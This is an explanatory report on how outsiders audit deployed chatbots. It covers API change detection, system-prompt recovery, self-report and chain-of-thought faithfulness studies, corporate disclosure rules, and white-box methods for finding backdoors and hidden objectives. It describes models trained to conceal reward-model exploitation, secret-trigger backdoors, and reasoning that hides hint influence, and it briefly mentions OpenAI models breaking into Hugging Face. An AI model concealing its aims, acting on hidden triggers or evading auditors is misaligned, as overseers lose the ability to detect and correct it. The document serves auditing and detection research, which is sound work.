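An investigator who has neither the suspected prompt nor a service that accepts a fixed list of questions may still be able to identify the model from ordinary conversation. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had one language model converse with others on subjects such as customer support and negotiation. A classifier used word choice, punctuation and reply length to identify which of six models wrote the replies, and it was right 98% of the time. It was right 95% of the time even when distinguishing two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

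The classifier can only identify models it was trained on. The six models tested also differed more from one another than successive versions of one model usually do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a classifier could have distinguished the April 2025 version of GPT-4o from the previous one by conversation alone.

Identifying a system prompt was harder. A classifier could tell which of two known prompts was in use 91.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell below 80% when the two prompts were paraphrases of each other. With more candidates, accuracy was just over 63%.

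White and colleagues then trained another model to judge whether two conversations came from the same hidden configuration, including configurations it had never seen. On new system prompts, its AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each side and 0.94 with 50. It also worked on the public assistants of five airlines, whose prompts the researchers did not know. After the researchers removed the airlines' names, cut the opening turn, and disguised destinations and flight details, the AUC was 0.867 with one pair of conversations and 0.927 with 50.

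Most reported matches can be wrong even when the AUC is high. With 50 conversations from each side, one setting of the test caught 76.1% of true matches and wrongly reported a match for 7.3% of non-matching pairs. If one in 100 compared pairs is a true match, about nine in ten reported matches will be wrong at that setting.

In the main experiment, both sides of every pair used the same base model, so a "different" verdict could only mean a different prompt. In a commercial product, it could also mean that the weights had changed. Running both tests would help a little. If the first still identifies the same base model but the second detects a different configuration, a new prompt and light fine-tuning of that model both become more likely.

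### Testing for a particular document

Similar tests can show whether a chatbot has access to a particular document, even when the tester can't see what the system retrieves. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes writing natural-sounding questions that a system can probably answer only if the document is in its retrieval store. *E-MIA* (2026) turns specific facts from the document into exam questions in four formats and grades the answers.

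On an exam of ten questions with four options each, someone guessing would get at least eight right about once in 2,400 attempts, so a score of eight is strong evidence that the chatbot has the information. It is weaker evidence that the information came from the document store, so the tester should also give the exam to the same model through the developer interface, with no retrieval. Helm and colleagues avoided this problem by using a company they had invented, which no model could have read about in training.

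Testing whether a text was in the training data is harder. Helm and colleagues note that such tests typically need the probabilities of individual tokens, which many services don't reveal. Testing for a reward signal in this way is harder still, because the signal consists of scores and has no text to base an exam on.

### Noticing that a service has changed

Often the tester has no particular prompt or document in mind and only wants to know whether the chatbot has changed since last month. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a comparison of two samples, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. They measured similarity by counting the positions where two replies have the same token, which is simpler than using embeddings.

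With about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as weights stored at lower precision. They applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models that summer, and 11 gave replies that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights.

The test could also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the prompts. After the researchers trained a Llama model on computer code, the test detected a difference in how the model continued passages from Wikipedia. This makes it easier to notice a change in the weights without knowing what the provider trained the model to do. But the subject of the altered replies may be a poor guide to the subject of the training.

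Later tests are cheap enough to run every day. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break the tie. A model gives each token a numerical score, and if the scores of two leading tokens differ by *d*, the odds between them at temperature *T* are:

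**odds = exp(d / T)**

If the two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to 50.2%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough to detect the change.

On a set of deliberately altered models, the method had an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier method that used only replies and cost the same. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The public change log of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that one of these changes happened because the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. For most of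 the others, the researchers could date the change but not explain it.

Tests that respond to any change generally can't identify which change occurred. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a service 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. The researchers tried five alterations on a model they ran themselves: another model family, a newer version, different software for running the model, lower precision and a lower temperature. The first four set off an alarm at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect and set off the same alarm.

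In December 2025 the monitor detected a change at Parasail, a company that runs open models for customers. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm even when a model's weights have not changed.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also treats lower precision, fine-tuning, an injected prompt and a complete change of model as the same kind of deviation. Its test compares one reply from the service with many from a local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the two models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to take any rank among the local ones.

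### Separating real changes from harmless ones

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, wanted to detect when a provider steers a chatbot's opinions. They adapted a test that Levin and colleagues designed to check whether a service uses a known system prompt. The tester asks a few open questions about religion or politics, averages the vectors of the replies, and uses a permutation test to compare that average with one from an earlier date.

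Researchers tried the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Some of the altered prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and the questions didn't mention it either. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. On Grok 4, it compared xAI's published prompt with and without an added conservative Christian outlook, and made no mistakes in 50 comparisons. Regular checks of this kind on Grok in May 2025 would probably have revealed the altered prompt even without the strange answers about baseball.

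But the test is sensitive enough to detect a typing error in a system prompt, so a template that inserts today's date could trigger an alarm every day. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) describes a similar problem with the tester's own questions, where putting dots in a person's name can produce a statistically significant difference if the sample is large enough. It proposes comparing a chatbot's replies with the range that equivalent wordings produce and counting only differences outside that range.

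*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, applies the same idea to providers. It addresses fraud in which a service secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. Honest services that run the same weights also differ, because they choose their own temperatures and default system prompts. The researchers adjusted two earlier tests to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a service that used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies.

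Their own method relies on a new temperature or default prompt tending to raise or lower the probability of all the replies under the advertised model, while substitution makes a few replies very improbable and leaves the rest alone. The method runs the advertised model locally to score each reply, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look odd. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution of 10% of replies. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 honest services.

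This test comes closer than the others to separating a change of weights from a change of prompt, but only for a mixture of two models and only when the tester has the advertised weights. It removes the prompt's effect as noise and doesn't try to identify the prompt. It also had trouble detecting a substitute that resembles an ordinary update. With default settings, it never detected the substitution when 10% of a Qwen model's replies came from the previous version hosted on the developer's own platform, but it did so 69% of the time when another company hosted that same version.

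### From an alarm to a cause

Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, and they expect fine-tuning and retrieval to be harder to isolate. A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that classify the mechanism responsible, rather than detecting a change or a known property.

The method of Helm and colleagues could in principle identify which mechanism produced a behaviour. A researcher would produce the same behaviour separately with a prompt, fine-tuning and retrieved documents, label each system by its mechanism, and train a classifier on the systems' outputs. The classifier would have to work on behaviours and models outside its training data, since otherwise it might only have learned that the fine-tuned systems in that collection wrote shorter replies. Even a good classifier would have difficulty classifying a system if a developer had distilled its prompt into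 the weights.

For now, a tester can combine these tests with the comparisons in the previous section by running them repeatedly on both a chat product and the developer interface with no system prompt. If both change at the same time, new weights become a more likely cause, but so does a hardware switch like Parasail's.

Finding no change is also weak evidence if the questions don't bring out the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared models with a hidden behaviour to control models without it. The researchers tried ten techniques for drawing the behaviour out and collected 100 replies from each model for each technique. The behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

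## What models and companies say about the cause

A user can ask the chatbot why it behaves as it does, or read what the company has published. Both take less effort than collecting hundreds of replies, and either may point to the right cause. But a chatbot has much better access to its system prompt than to its training, and companies choose most of what they disclose.

### What a model can report about itself

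A model can copy its system prompt word for word because the prompt is text in its context. Reward-based fine-tuning can make flattery more likely by adjusting the weights, but it leaves the model with no record of the answers it gave or the scores they earned. If a user asks why the model flatters people, it generates a likely answer, as it would to any other question. People have written a great deal about how chatbots learn to flatter, so the answer can be fluent and plausible even when the real cause was different.

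Models can still describe some habits they learned from examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models gave answers such as "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked a model to put numbers on its own preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two products of one kind, such as condos, using five random weights for features like ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights. They then calculated the weight the model gave each feature from its new choices, and separately asked the model to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.54, where 0 means no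 relation and 1 a perfect one, so the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the model's preferences. For the original GPT-4o, which could only guess, the correlation was 0.10. Training the model on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74.

These models described what they had learned but not how they had learned it. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examined themselves, since the training that produced a habit might also have produced a matching self-description. A model may also have a habit long before it can describe that habit. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-reports lagged far behind the trained skill during training, then appeared suddenly.

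Self-reports did much worse in a test closer to what an investigator needs. Blandfort and Pawar measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), including one of how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and measured behaviour.

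| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models evidently had a general idea of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, whatever the subject. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, the models' predictions were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves.

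Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might report a preference about condos but not how often it flatters users. The preference affects the model's calculations whenever it compares two condos, so training can connect it to a report, but a rate across thousands of conversations does not appear in any single calculation. If ChatGPT attributes its flattery to human ratings, it may be repeating the usual explanation for chatbots. A tester could ask several other models why they flatter users, and if they give the same explanation, ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence about ChatGPT in particular.

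A model may describe its habits without revealing what connects them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this aim. In reply to 100 general questions, it disclosed 2 of its 52 habits. After the team attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights they had trained to make models describe their own habits, it disclosed 16, but it never stated that it was trying to earn high scores from reward models. This is a hard case because the model was trained to conceal its aim, but in a separate test on ordinary Qwen3 models with implanted habits, under 10% of replies without an adapter described the habit. Outsiders can't attach an adapter to a model whose weights are private.

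### Whether displayed reasoning names the real influence

Some products display the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. To test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, researchers plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone, the average was 53.9%. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

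These figures depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

The final answer reveals less than the reasoning about what influenced a model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a mismatch between reasoning and answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where models had followed a misleading hint. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Someone who sees only the answer will therefore miss many influences that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

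Some researchers object that reasoning can be accurate without mentioning the hint, an argument made in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). Suppose a hint makes a model consider one option more carefully, and it then finds a sound argument for that option. The written argument did lead to the answer, though it omits what prompted it. The paper also warns against assuming that a hint shaped the reasoning because the model mentions it. A model may mention a hint while checking its finished answer, even if the hint had no effect on the earlier steps.

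*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to investigate such cases. The researcher cuts the reasoning off at some point, has the model write the rest many times, and records how often each answer appears. Repeating this at later points shows where the hinted answer became likely. A jump after one sentence would suggest that the hint had its effect there, while a slow rise would suggest a small bias that built up without being mentioned. The method requires control over the reasoning text, which chat products don't normally provide.

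The hints in these experiments were text in the context, like a system prompt or a retrieved page. Reward training leaves no such text for the model to mention. Young cites a finding that when reward training increased models' use of hints, they acknowledged this use less than 2% of the time. An instruction or page mentioned in the displayed reasoning is a good lead to test, but one that isn't mentioned may still have affected the answer. Grok 4's visible searches for Musk's posts were better evidence than an explanation would have been, because they were actions with results that other people could reproduce.

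### Grok's contradictory answers in May 2025

When Grok kept bringing up South Africa on 14 May 2025, users asked it why. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok's replies cited an instruction to accept the claim of white genocide. A longer explanation from Grok, which International Business Times attributes to Guardian reporting, added that its creators "viewed it as racially motivated".

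CNBC asked Grok, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?" On Wednesday, Grok replied that it appeared to have had such an instruction. By Thursday morning, its answer had changed to "No, I wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". In another reply, Grok said the cause was a fault involving over-weighted training data and that xAI had not deliberately directed it to raise the subject.

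xAI later announced that someone had changed the prompt, so the explanation on Wednesday was broadly right and the one about training data was wrong. Yet both of the answers CNBC received may have been consistent with Grok's context at the time. On Wednesday, the context contained the altered prompt. By Thursday morning the behaviour had stopped, which suggests that xAI had already removed the alteration. Grok does not remember a prompt that the software no longer supplies.

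Even the explanation that was broadly right included details Grok probably couldn't have known. Prompts don't normally include information about who wrote an instruction, why, or whether the author had permission. xAI described the change as unauthorised, but Grok attributed it to its creators in general. Because xAI never published the altered text, outsiders can't compare it with Grok's account.

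The question can also produce a false confession. Suppose a bot with a hidden instruction says it has one in 80% of replies, while a bot without one says so in 40%, because the question suggests it or because posts in the thread are already speculating about it. With these invented figures, a confession only doubles the odds that the instruction exists. A tester can estimate the second figure by asking about a subject that nobody suspects, such as "Did someone program you to discuss lighthouses?" If the bot often says yes, its confession about South Africa is weak evidence of a hidden instruction.

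### Checking a system prompt that a model recites

Outsiders often recover hidden system prompts. A system prompt recited by a chatbot is more useful than the chatbot's explanation of its behaviour, because a tester can check the prompt's text in several ways.

A tester can check whether the wording stays the same in new conversations and on other people's accounts. Copied text should be nearly identical each time, while invented text will tend to vary. Suppose a model that is inventing text has a 90% chance of choosing the most likely word at each of 50 steps. The chance that two separate replies both consist entirely of those words is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. At a temperature of zero, however, the same request could produce the same invention every time, so the tester should also vary the request. Small differences between accounts don't prove that the text was invented, because the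 template may insert a date or omit a feature that one user lacks.

The tester can also compare the recital with any version the company has published. A match is most convincing when the company published the text only after someone had recovered it. If the text was already public, the model might have learned it in training or found it through search. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a genuine recital could contain passages that the published version lacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) cites Willison's finding that Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of various tools.

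The tester can then run the model through the developer interface with and without the recited text, as with a published prompt. If the behaviour appears only with the text, the wording may still be inexact, because a paraphrase might have the same effect. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the recited text may be incomplete.

A genuine prompt can still lead investigators to the wrong cause, as the line about the user's "vibe" did with GPT-4o.

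### What companies publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chat products. It found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, though OpenAI did publish the prompt for Codex.

A history of changes to a system prompt is more useful than a single published version. If a behaviour begins on the day of an edit, a tester can run the old and new prompts on the same model and compare the replies. Anthropic promised to log its changes online. The Institute counted four updates for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and one each for the five other models it listed.

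A published prompt may differ from the one the model receives. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, xAI publishes template files, which don't show how the software filled them in for a particular user. The public copy can also fall behind the product. A line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 was missing from the history of its published prompts. Willison criticised xAI for updating the public copy by hand and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically.

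Other documents cover different parts of a deployment. They include behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and system cards, which describe a model and the company's tests of it. The table shows what an outsider can learn about the three mechanisms from each kind of document.

| Document | Reward-based fine-tuning | System prompt | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompt | Indirect clues, such as a line suppressing a habit | The wording and, with a history, the dates of edits | Instructions about when to search |
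| Release notes | The date of an announced model | Some product changes | New search features |
| Behaviour specification | The intended result | Which instructions should take priority | How the model should treat outside text |
| System card | A broad account of training, with test results | Sometimes results with and without a prompt | Sometimes results with search tools |
| Incident report | The reward at fault, if the company names it | The line at fault, if the company quotes it | What the system searched for or found |

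Reward signals are the most important omission. To check OpenAI's explanation of the flattery in April 2025, an outsider would need the scores each reward gave to flattering and plain replies, and each reward's weight in the total. The instructions to raters might also show whether the company had asked for warmth or agreement. A specification provides none of this, and training can reward flattery even when the specification forbids it.

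OpenAI's report on the goblins came unusually close to establishing the cause by identifying one reward, but it did not include the scores that would show how strongly that reward pushed the model towards mentioning goblins.

A company's documents about retrieval may include an instruction to consult many sources, but outsiders can't learn from it which pages the search returned on a given day. A log of search results would show this, though it could also contain users' private questions, so a company has a good reason not to publish it.

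### How incentives affect an explanation

Companies have internal logs, old weights and training data that outsiders lack, so their incident reports are often the best evidence of a cause. But they also have reasons to prefer blaming a prompt over blaming a reward. A company can delete a line in a prompt, which suggests that the problem is already over. If it blames a reward, it raises questions about other habits the same training may have produced, and answering them fully could reveal methods competitors would like to copy.

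xAI's statement about South Africa blamed an unauthorised change. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the company said that the change had bypassed its review process and promised to prevent employees from doing this again. This explained how the edit could have reached users, but it also separated the edit from company policy. Platformer observed that the statement was short on details and that Musk often shared similar claims about violence against white South Africans. That doesn't show that Musk had any part in the change. It does mean that xAI had an interest in describing it as one person's breach of the rules, and outsiders had no access to the records that could confirm this.

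An explanation deserves more trust when outsiders can test it, as they could by changing Claude Code's effort setting or removing the goblin lines from Codex. It is also easier to believe an admission that embarrasses the company, such as OpenAI's statement that expert testers had noticed something slightly wrong with GPT-4o before its release. But a company can admit one mistake and omit another, so a candid tone is not evidence that the account is complete.

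A company's early statements are less reliable than its later ones because a company under pressure may publish before it has finished comparing versions, as OpenAI did with its first account of the flattery. The date of an explanation, and whether the company has since revised it, can therefore matter as much as its content.

### What companies must disclose in late 2026

Most of the new duties concern whether a user is talking to an AI, what data a company trained its models on, or what information a regulator or buyer may request. None of the rules below requires a company to publish its reward signals.

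According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, chatbots in the European Union must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also had the power to demand technical documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, get access to models for evaluation, and order corrections. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office could use these powers to ask a company about a reward used in training, but the answer would go into the regulator's files and would not be published.

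The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An outsider with good evidence that a chatbot has changed could therefore submit it to officials with the power to ask why, if the complaint concerns a suspected breach of the law. Regulators still depend partly on companies' voluntary statements. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

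Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, covering at least twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). A summary may give a dataset's source and collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). An outsider might learn from a summary that a company used people's ratings of answers, but the company need not disclose which answers the raters preferred or how heavily it weighted their ratings.

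xAI is challenging the law in court. Its complaint argues that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The company's appeal reached a hearing on 18 November 2026, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

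Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing conversation and company. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that these laws focus on telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises and preventing false claims of professional qualifications. Telling users that a companion is an AI does not explain why it has become more agreeable. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

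Federal purchasing rules bear more directly on cause because agencies must ask vendors for model, system or data cards that include a summary of training, along with an acceptable-use policy, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo that told agencies to add terms on "Unbiased AI Principles" to new contracts for language models. It applies to solicitations and orders issued after its date. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) required its own version department-wide.

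ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may also request details of post-training, the stage that includes reward-based fine-tuning, and of changes by third parties. A department that buys a chatbot can therefore ask which rewards shaped it, while an ordinary user has no right to an answer. The vendor has to reply only to the department, so the public may not see what it says. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies would also find it hard to check a vendor's answer themselves, because OMB advises them to avoid terms that would force vendors to hand over model weights.

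## Looking inside models whose weights are available

Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other developers publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone who downloads one of these models can run it without the provider's prompts, filters or search system, and can often compare it with its version from before fine-tuning.

### Controlling the whole context

On their own machine, observers choose every token of the context. If they leave out the system prompt, memory and retrieved text, the expression from the first section shrinks to:

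**p(answer | user message; weights)**

A behaviour that remains must come from the weights or from the wording of the question. Asking the question in many ways helps to tell which, since a behaviour that appears under every wording doesn't depend on any one of them.

The observer should first check that the context is empty. Software for running open models usually puts the user's message into a template, and some templates add a default system prompt. The observer should also check that they have downloaded the right model. DeepSeek's smaller "R1" models, for example, answer questions that the full-size one avoids.

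A behaviour that disappears is harder to interpret, because the provider's prompt or filter may have caused it, or training may have tied it to a prompt the observer has removed.

An observer who has downloaded the weights can also run tests that chat products seldom allow. They can write the first words of the model's reply, have the model continue plain text without the chat format, or have it write the user's next message.

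None of these tests can separate the effects of one kind of training from those of another. To do that, the observer needs a second model to compare with the first.

### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

When a model reads text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the same text produces slightly different activations afterwards. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used these differences to infer the subject of a model's training without seeing the training data.

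They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they took the activations from a layer halfway through the network, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result over all the passages:

**δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)**

Suppose each list has only three numbers. On one passage, fine-tuning changes them from (2, 0, 1) to (2.1, 0.9, 1), and on another from (−1, 3, 0) to (−1.1, 4.1, 0). The differences are (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (−0.1, 1.1, 0), and their average is (0, 1, 0). Averaging cancels the effects specific to each passage and leaves the shift that fine-tuning added to both.

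The researchers turned δ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model then gave a high probability. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Second, they added a scaled copy of δ to the model's activations while it wrote. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead.

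They tested 33 altered models, built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. GPT-5 acted as the investigator, and a second model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad subject, while higher grades required specific details. The table shows the percentage of models on which GPT-5 reached each grade.

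| What the investigator had | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39 | 1 |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91 | 30 |

These traces are clear partly because the training was narrow. If every training example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples better by treating all text as possibly about baking. When the researchers removed the shift along δ, three models they examined predicted their training documents worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. The researchers concluded that the shift was probably a form of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the training examples too closely.

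The researchers had used 40,000 documents to teach each false fact, and mixing in just 4,000 ordinary, unrelated ones made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was mixed in, which may explain part of the weakening in that model.

Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, so the method is better at finding a narrow addition to a model, such as a batch of documents on one political subject, than at explaining why a general-purpose chatbot flatters people. Finding a narrow addition may not require the version of the model from just before it was made. In tests with five false facts, the investigator did about as well when the researchers compared the altered model with the purely pretrained one instead.

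### Reading the change in the weights

An observer can also subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. This requires no text, but the result is billions of small numbers. Goel, Kim and colleagues trained models to describe these differences in words in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025).

The researchers made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of each of five small models. Each version had a favourite topic, such as basketball, but brought it up only when the user's message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 versions, labelled with their topics, to train an adapter like the ones in the previous section. They attached it to each of the remaining 100 versions and asked, "What topic were you trained on?"

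For comparison, they tried black-box methods, in which another model guessed the topic from the replies alone. The table gives the average score, from 1 for an unrelated topic to 5 for the right one.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 ordinary questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Adapter, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

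The adapter did as well as an interviewer who knew the code, while an interviewer without the code learned almost nothing. But an adapter trained to report the code itself failed on all 100 versions. An observer could therefore learn that a model has a hidden interest in basketball without learning the code that triggers it.

The adapters worked only on the kind of change they had learned to describe. The one trained on favourite topics scored 1.25 on versions of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on news stories. Its score also dropped to 2.75 when fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. An adapter that describes the effects of rewards would probably need to learn from many reward-trained models, each labelled with the habit its reward encouraged.

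Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid the need for labelled examples. They split the change in a layer's weights into separate directions, ordered by size:

**ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …**

Each *u* is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and its σ is the size of the change. Text that produces unusually strong activity along one of the leading directions is a clue to what the model learned. In public chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, this method revealed training on mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could check some of their findings against it.

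They also examined a model that other researchers had sabotaged during reward-based fine-tuning so that it obeyed harmful requests containing a secret phrase. One direction cleanly separated prompts with the phrase from those without it. Reward training can therefore leave a detectable change in the weights, at least when it teaches something as sharply defined as a response to a secret phrase.

All fine-tuning changes a model, so a suspicious difference means little until it is compared with the changes that harmless fine-tuning makes. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) includes this comparison in a one-page summary of a weight change, which a language model then reviews. According to one such summary, the update makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", and none of 22 harmless fine-tunes has this effect.

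### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains an unusual behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. The best-known example, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), used a model with the hidden aim of exploiting reward models' biases. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

AI agents have since played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, inspect its activations and search its training data. The agent succeeded in 13% of single runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses, so the researchers pooled the findings of many runs, which raised the success rate to 42%. Inspecting the activations and searching the training data were both key to winning, but users of commercial chatbots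 can't do either.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, by training the model on either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

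With ordinary chat and control of the system prompt, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool had a second model write many varied openings for plain texts, which the target model then continued. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped less and sometimes made results worse. One was meant to make the model more honest, but it produced confessions to faults the model didn't have and reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

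One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and no tool based on activations helped. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

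Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned to hide it by imitating replies that gave nothing away. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had learned to hide it through a method that also penalises confessions. That method is the closest thing in the test to reward training, but the researchers used it mainly to hide the behaviours, not to create them.

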